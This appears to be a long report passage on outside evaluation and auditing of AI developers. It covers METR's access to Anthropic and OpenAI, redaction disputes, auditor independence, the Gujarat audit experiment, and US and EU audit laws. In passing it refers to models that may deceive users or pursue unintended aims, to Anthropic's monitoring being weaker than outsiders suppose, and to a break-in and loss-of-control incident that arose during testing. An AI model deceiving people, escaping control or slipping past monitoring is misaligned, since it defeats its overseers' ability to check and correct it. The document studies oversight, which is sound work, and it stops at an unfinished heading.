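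The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, replied with an open letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories asked companies to give evaluators the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as internal assessors. They also wanted evaluators to be able to reach the company's board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and they asked each company to admit evaluators with different specialities and points of view. The forum's members stand to gain from this access, but most of the conditions would protect any evaluator, including their competitors.

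Access to the board is a sensible demand that is easy to overlook. An evaluator who finds that managers are ignoring a danger needs to be able to tell someone above those managers. Otherwise, the evaluator may have to choose between staying silent and fighting the company in public.

Anthropic created a problem for independence when it agreed to pay its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said in its announcement of the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it depends less on the fee than a small specialist firm would, but it still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

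Publication proved harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside their offices could take valuable methods to a rival. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

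Companies have reason to fear for their trade secrets, since an embedded evaluator may see how a company trains its next model months before anyone else does. But the proposed remedies have drawbacks. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. These observers would learn which staff talk to the evaluators and about what, and staff may already be wary because OpenAI has dismissed researchers who dealt with evaluators. Another proposal was to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also make companies harder to compare and leave each evaluator more dependent on one of them.

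A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, training details may explain why a model deceives its users, but they may also be what a competitor would most like to copy. No contract wording can remove this conflict entirely, so the contract has to specify who resolves it.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports by newer firms until they have learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

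Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but it can't reveal what was redacted.

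These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI. Agreeing on a list of categories in advance prevents a company from reading a draft and then labelling an embarrassing fact a trade secret. The right to criticise redactions also gives the company a reason to make fewer of them. How well the terms work depends largely on how broadly Anthropic interprets "architecture".

### Three reports on Anthropic

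METR's recent work on Anthropic shows that a company's formal right to redact a review is a poor guide to what readers will see. On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR had negotiated the work before the new terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions.

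Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading material withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. However, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise the company's reasoning but could not check most of the facts behind it.

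The veto is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had told Reuters a week earlier, that established evaluators decide for themselves what to publish. Anthropic may have been describing its practice, since it did not use the veto on this review. But an unused veto can still influence what an evaluator writes, and a company is most tempted to use one when the findings are worst.

METR had much more access when it studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, though its access to internal systems and unreleased models was still restricted. It spent 11 weeks between August and October examining internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending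 on how the team analysed the benchmarks.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens by disclosing that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

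In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This assessment became public even though it was uncomfortable for Anthropic.

Redaction therefore removed much of the evidence from the study with the most access but nothing from the review with the least. This is probably to be expected, because an evaluator who has seen few secrets has few to remove. Deeper access can thus produce a better-informed conclusion that outsiders are less able to check, so its credibility depends more on whether they trust the evaluator.

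### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. The evidence on ties comes partly from METR, which has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts company staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

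Similar complaints have come from people with very different politics. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives say existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading companies. Others object to links with effective altruism, a movement that has funded and staffed much of AI safety research. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to a safety researcher who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left for METR. METR says that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that the board appointment came after the investigation ended.

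AI companies and safety officials defend the arrangement by saying that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well placed to judge its models. This is true, and a rule as strict as the one for accountants might disqualify many of the people able to do the work. An evaluator could deal with the worst cases through milder rules, such as keeping staff with close personal ties to a developer off that job, or making staff wait a year or two before examining a former employer.

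Shared outlook is a harder problem than friendship, and it doesn't always favour the company. Someone who worries about AI catastrophe may be quicker to find danger than a neutral observer would be. The greater risk may be in what evaluators choose to examine. If they and the developers agree that loss of control is the central danger, they may study it thoroughly and never check how a model treats older job applicants. This is a good argument for the open letter's demand that companies admit evaluators with different perspectives. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

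Gyges's objection about authority is the strongest of the three. Bank supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic has promised METR a great deal, but it could withdraw that promise. Curi quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI making the same complaint about voluntary transparency in general, that it is "only based on their goodwill". METR at least has the money to walk away. In August 2026, it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so losing one company's cooperation would not close it down, but METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable.

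### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence about auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

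The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 plants. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

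Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot). Re-checks showed that 59% actually did, so auditors wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that they picked numbers to satisfy the regulator.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with plants under the old one. The drop was modest, but it happened without any change to the pollution limits.

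Few studies of auditing are this persuasive, because random assignment rules out the explanation that cleaner plants had simply hired more honest auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together, so it remains unclear which had the most effect. The experiment also tested only some of the five questions. Random assignment changed who chose the auditor and central payment changed who paid, but under both systems the auditors measured much the same things and sent their reports to the regulator.

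The result should carry over best to routine audits of narrow products. Many companies sell hiring software, many firms could learn to audit it, and someone else can remeasure selection rates. A regulator could send a second auditor to resubmit the 840 invented applications from the supermarket example and compare the counts. The regulator could also collect fees from all developers and assign the auditors itself.

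Random assignment and re-checking are much harder to apply to frontier models. Random assignment needs a large pool of qualified auditors, and only a few organisations now have the skill and security clearance to examine the most capable models. Re-checking needs something definite to measure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that there isn't yet a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. She adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies don't make the kind of standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. A second team might therefore disagree with METR about Anthropic's risk even if neither team was careless or dishonest.

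A second evaluator could still re-check some parts of a frontier evaluation, for example by rerunning a test of hacking ability on the same model or repeating METR's search for the transcripts behind 100 random messages. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Where judgement is unavoidable, publishing the evidence partly substitutes for a re-check, because other experts can see whether they would reach the same conclusion. They can't do this if the evidence is heavily redacted.

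Central payment is the easiest part of the Gujarat design to copy. It needs neither a large pool of auditors nor an agreed measurement, and Anthropic has already said it would prefer something like it. But the Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could punish plants, whereas a report on an AI company may reach nobody with that power.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Readers of an audit also need a way to tell a brief visit from a long and sceptical investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At higher levels, the auditor has more access, spends more time, examines more and, above all, assumes less about the company's honesty.

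At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information and looks more closely at how the organisation is run. Level 3 requires far more independent confirmation, and level 4 requires continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as roughly the best current practice and want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon. The top levels depend on technical methods that nobody has finished developing.

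The scale would make some of the differences described above easier to see. METR's October review relied on a single document written by the company, while the six days at OpenAI included a check on whether the data were complete, yet both appeared as independent work by METR. A high level doesn't make up for a narrow scope, because an auditor might verify one harmless claim to the strictest standard. A level is therefore useful only with a plain statement of what the auditor examined and what the company excluded.

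Someone also has to check that auditors deserve the level they claim. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body for AI auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, is a close parallel in finance. It registers firms that audit listed companies, inspects samples of their work and can fine or bar them. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees on the audited companies.

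An AI version of this body could make several of the Gujarat reforms possible. It could pay auditors from a pool of fees collected from developers, assign them from a list of approved firms, and repeat a sample of their tests. Auditors could also report to it when a client cut off their access. The body would have to recruit from the same small community as the auditors, at least at first, so it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and some members from outside the field. It would also need legal powers over developers, because a voluntary body could remove bad auditors from its list but could not force a company to restore an auditor's access.

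## Laws and proposals that require AI audits

METR could examine the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI gave it access. A law can make the company's consent unnecessary. But lawmakers have sometimes required an audit without deciding what it should measure or what happens afterwards, so a company can comply while telling the public almost nothing.

A workable audit duty has to settle six things:

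1. Coverage: which organisations and systems need an audit, and who decides whether a particular system counts.
2. The standard: what the auditor measures the system against.
3. Access: what the company must show the auditor.
4. The auditor: what skills and independence the auditor needs.
5. Publication: who sees the report, and how much of it.
6. Consequences: what happens after a bad result, and what happens if the company never commissions an audit.

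### New York City's hiring law

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, long enough ago for researchers to study its effects. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

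The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio compares its selection rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose the supermarket's program simply sorted its 4,000 applicants into "interview" and "reject", and every applicant was a Black or white man or woman.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
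|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,400 | 448 | 32% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,500 | 450 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Black men | 500 | 130 | 26% | 0.81 |
| Black women | 600 | 132 | 22% | 0.69 |

An auditor who compared only the sexes would find a ratio of 0.91 for women, and one who compared only races would find 0.77 for Black applicants. The city's rules require both calculations and a combined one, which shows that Black women do worse than either figure suggests.

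Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the chain could go on using the program with a ratio of 0.69, even though federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under them, which gives employers a reason to keep bad results off their websites.

When a tool gives scores, as the supermarket's program does, the auditor instead counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. A program could therefore give nearly all the scores above 70 to white men and still have ratios close to 1, as long as similar shares of each group scored above the median. The law also leaves out age and disability, so the rejected 56-year-old would learn nothing about her own complaint from the summary.

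Local Law 144 is also weak on access and qualifications. It puts its duties on employers and gives the auditor no right to examine the developer's model or records. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the developer, but needs no licence or proof of competence.

The law's coverage has caused the most trouble. It applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that tells its recruiters to weigh the score equally with the cover letter can plausibly claim that the law does not apply, even if the recruiters rarely read cover letters.

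*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) studied whether employers complied. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

An employer with no audit on its website may be ignoring its duty, but it may also have no hiring tool, or have one that it considers too unimportant to its decisions to count. Outsiders can't tell which is true, because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and does not have to report or explain that decision. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance. Neither they nor anyone else can work out a rate of violations from the websites alone.

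A regulator could ask the employers directly, but New York City's regulator has rarely done so. The State Comptroller's office audited the city's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. Staff at the city's helpline sent three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place.

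A complaint-based system was always likely to fail here, because rejected applicants rarely know that a program scored them. The size of the fines is less of a problem. They run from $500 to $1,500 for each day of unlawful use, so a year of violations could cost an employer more than half a million dollars, but an employer that expects nobody to check can ignore that figure.

Requiring a short declaration from employers would fix much of the coverage problem. Every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants would have to say so and, if it thinks it doesn't need an audit, explain why. Investigators could then distinguish exempt employers from those that failed to disclose that they use such software.

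### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission publishes a list of them. Article 37 requires each company on the list to undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks that its recommendation systems create. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor needs proven expertise and can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the company can't use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row.

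Each report ends with an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages from the public version, but the Commission gets the full text. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

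Article 37 therefore answers all six questions, most of them well. Its main weakness is that the platform both chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. It also covers AI only when the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine. A résumé screener with a few hundred corporate customers is far below the threshold, no matter how many applicants it rejects.

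### California, New York and Illinois

American states have focused on frontier developers. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and does not require audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does not require them either, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Illinois adopted an audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the Illinois audits.

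All three put their main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. In California, a developer can meet this last requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

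Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's approach as a response to a dilemma in which lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that government can check. Ziosi and colleagues support this approach but think California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must make sure that it learns about serious incidents.

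The Hugging Face break-in shows why the second point matters. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in did not trigger a mandatory report. It began during a test, and nobody was hurt. The law's definition covers only events that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and it excludes some behaviour that arises during a test.

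The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) shortened the deadline to 72 hours but kept most of the definition. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer in Illinois could probably leave a similar break-in unreported too.

The Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Each year the developer must hire an outside auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free credits like those METR accepted from OpenAI would disqualify an auditor.

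The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These precautions are sensible for dangerous material, but a developer could also use them to slow an unwelcome audit. The act grants access only to materials, so an auditor who wanted to question engineers or test a model might have to argue that the word covers those activities. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that rules like these require security and privacy but offer little guidance on how to achieve them. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill.

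The Illinois act sets the vaguest standard. The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, chiefly the duty to follow its own framework. A developer that promises little can therefore get a clean report easily. For example, a company that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would be more likely to pass than one that promised to delay any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which may expose a company with an empty framework, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

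Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as confidentiality allows. Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. If they request access to the report itself, the developer may still redact it. They therefore receive less information than the Commission does under the Digital Services Act, and may have to go to court to find out whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

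The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones. A company violates the act if it fails to commission an audit or breaks its own framework, so an audit that finds a breach could lead to a penalty. But $1 million is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Nobody else can sue under the act, and it doesn't give any official the power to withdraw a model.

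Illinois avoids null compliance by requiring large frontier developers, from January 2027, to file a yearly disclosure statement before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The agency publishes a list of those that have filed, and because only a handful of companies train such models, a missing name would be easy to notice.

### What the EU can demand from developers

The EU's AI Act relies more on the regulator's own inspectors than on hired auditors. Article 91 lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge whether it complies. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

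The AI Office can use Article 92 when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. A systemic risk is roughly a danger to the EU as a whole from the most capable models. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it.

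Article 92 of the EU AI Act removes most of the developer's influence over the evaluator, because the Commission decides when to evaluate a model, which questions to ask and who does it. But the Commission doesn't have to carry out an evaluation in any given year, and an AI Office short of specialists may use the power rarely, so Article 92 is better suited to investigating suspected problems than to finding ones nobody suspects.

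Companies that accept the safety chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could pose systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. According to MINT Research, AVERI reads the code as requiring signatories to give these evaluators adequate access, information and time.

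The promise of outside evaluation has two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer has searched early and in good faith for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while few evaluators exist, but it lets a shortage of evaluators weaken the duty. The Code requires evaluations but doesn't require anyone to sign a conclusion about whether the company as a whole complies with the law.

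EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone part of the AI Act through an amendment called the digital omnibus. The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2025: duties began for developers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, with evaluations and fines.
- 2 August 2027: models that were on the market before August 2025 must comply.
- 2 December 2027: duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include hiring software. The original date was August 2026.
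- 2 August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery. The original date was August 2027.

Even after December 2027, a company that makes hiring software will normally assess its own compliance, because the AI Act requires an outside body to check only some kinds of high-risk system, and recruitment software is not one of them. The supermarket's applicants in Europe would gain a regulator who could inspect the program, but the law would not guarantee that anyone outside the company had checked it first.

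### Proposals in Congress

No US federal law requires AI audits. The most developed proposal began in June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The 269-page draft also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act's audit provisions went further than any state's. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a system in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would license auditors. Every developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether it had followed its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. The draft would also have protected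 AI whistleblowers.

In return, the draft would have overridden for three years state and local laws aimed specifically at AI model development. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

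On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, which Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes as the text for one part of the draft. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has two layers of audit:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
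| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| What the auditor judges | Whether the developer followed its framework | Also whether its framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Who can do the work | A competent third party | A licensed verification organisation |
| How often | Yearly | At least every six months |

The spending test covers companies that Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold would exclude, such as a laboratory that has raised several billion dollars from investors but sells very little. Such a laboratory could still train a dangerous model.

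The bill would fix several other weaknesses of the Illinois act. Auditors would have timely access to staff and systems as well as documents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could no longer pass an audit with a framework that commits it to nothing. A licensed verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. If an official thought the developer had redacted too much from the published version, the Under Secretary could read the original and decide. Theft of model weights would be reportable even if nobody was hurt, and so would loss of control, which would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

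If the verifier's report found problems, the developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix them, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Penalties would be up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million a day for violations of an emergency order.

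But developers would still choose their own verifiers. The bill would address this conflict of interest through licensing rules and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment to try to reproduce an earlier finding, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. How often the Under Secretary did this would probably matter more than the licensing rules, because a lenient verifier is unlikely to be caught unless someone checks its work.

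Verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where they had caused death or serious injury through wilful misconduct. Without this immunity, perhaps no firm would accept the job, since one catastrophe could bankrupt it. But immunity also removes an incentive to be careful, which the threat of losing a licence would have to replace.

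The bill would permanently bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate how organisations use AI, so Local Law 144, which binds employers, would very likely survive.

The bill sets no delay for its ban on state rules, but gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and commission an audit. Very large developers would have a year from the day the government licensed the first verifier with capacity to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, the Illinois audits due in January 2028 might never happen, and the federal ones would not have started. Congress could close this gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement takes effect.

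The House sent HB9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but the full House had not voted on any of them by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would make risk assessments and outside testing compulsory, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. This wait would apply without any finding of danger, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene only when a catastrophe was present or impending. Evaluators would therefore have time to study the new model before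 the company built on it.

### Capture, cost and missing standards

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The accusation is that a leading company wants rules it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Anthropic could pay for audits more easily than a new competitor could, and a company's proposal for rules it would have to follow deserves suspicion.

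The FRONTIER Act's high thresholds address much of this complaint, as long as they stay high. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. A firm that has spent less than a billion dollars on AI in three years would not need an audit. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them, so officials could not extend the audits to small firms without new legislation from Congress.

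Capture of auditors and regulators is harder to prevent in such a small field, and policy advice has the same problem. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one member of its writing group has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested either pooled industry funding or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act adopts these ideas, though either one would probably do more to make auditors independent than additional conflict-of-interest rules.

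Duplication is a more serious objection to audit rules than cost, because the companies covered spend billions of dollars on AI. A developer might owe similar documents to three states, Congress and the EU, each with its own definitions and deadlines. Illinois has a partial solution, which lets a developer satisfy the state's act by following a federal rule that the agency has recognised as equivalent or stricter, provided the rule also requires independent audits. States could recognise one another's audits in the same way, which would save developers much of the expense without leaving a gap in regulation while Congress deliberates.

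There is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase borrowed from accountancy, which has such standards. Goyal and colleagues list the lack of clear standards for an effective AI audit among the main obstacles that researchers have identified. The problem is deeper in the FRONTIER Act, whose verifiers must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, although no accepted method exists for estimating either. Each licence applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, so two verifiers could judge the same model by different tests.

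Laws could require audits before standards mature by starting with what auditors can already check, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the results support its public statements, and whether managers overruled the safety team. Auditors could also judge whether the safeguards are adequate and explain their reasoning, with penalties attached to those judgements only once the methods have improved. Waiting for mature standards may delay them, since auditors are unlikely to develop good methods without access to real companies.

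New York City's experience also suggests that a precise standard does not guarantee a useful audit. The impact ratio is a very exact measure that any competent auditor can calculate in an afternoon, but it misses much of what a rejected applicant would want to know.

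## Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems uninvited

If a hiring program is sold to the public or accepts applications from anyone, a university researcher may be able to test how it treats people over 50, even if no law requires an audit and the company hasn't agreed to one. But such testing often breaks the product's terms of service, and in the United States it can lead to a lawsuit or, much less likely, a prosecution.

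### Two tests of face analysis

The best-known evidence that uninvited testing improves products comes from software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In 2017, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran 1,270 portraits of members of parliament, from three African and three European countries, through programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that the programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results before publication.

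Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. Their paper *Actionable Auditing* (2019) gives these error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

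The three companies named in the first study cut their error rates on this group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points in just over a year. IBM and Microsoft had responded publicly to the study and released new versions before the second test, so the publicity very likely had some effect.

It is harder to say how much. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been worse from the start, and the other three might have improved anyway. The companies also knew which benchmark had embarrassed them, and could have tuned their programs to do well on similar portraits without improving as much on blurred or badly lit photographs. The study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, which assigned factories at random, but it was far cheaper to run and required only ordinary access to the companies' products.

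### Losing the account

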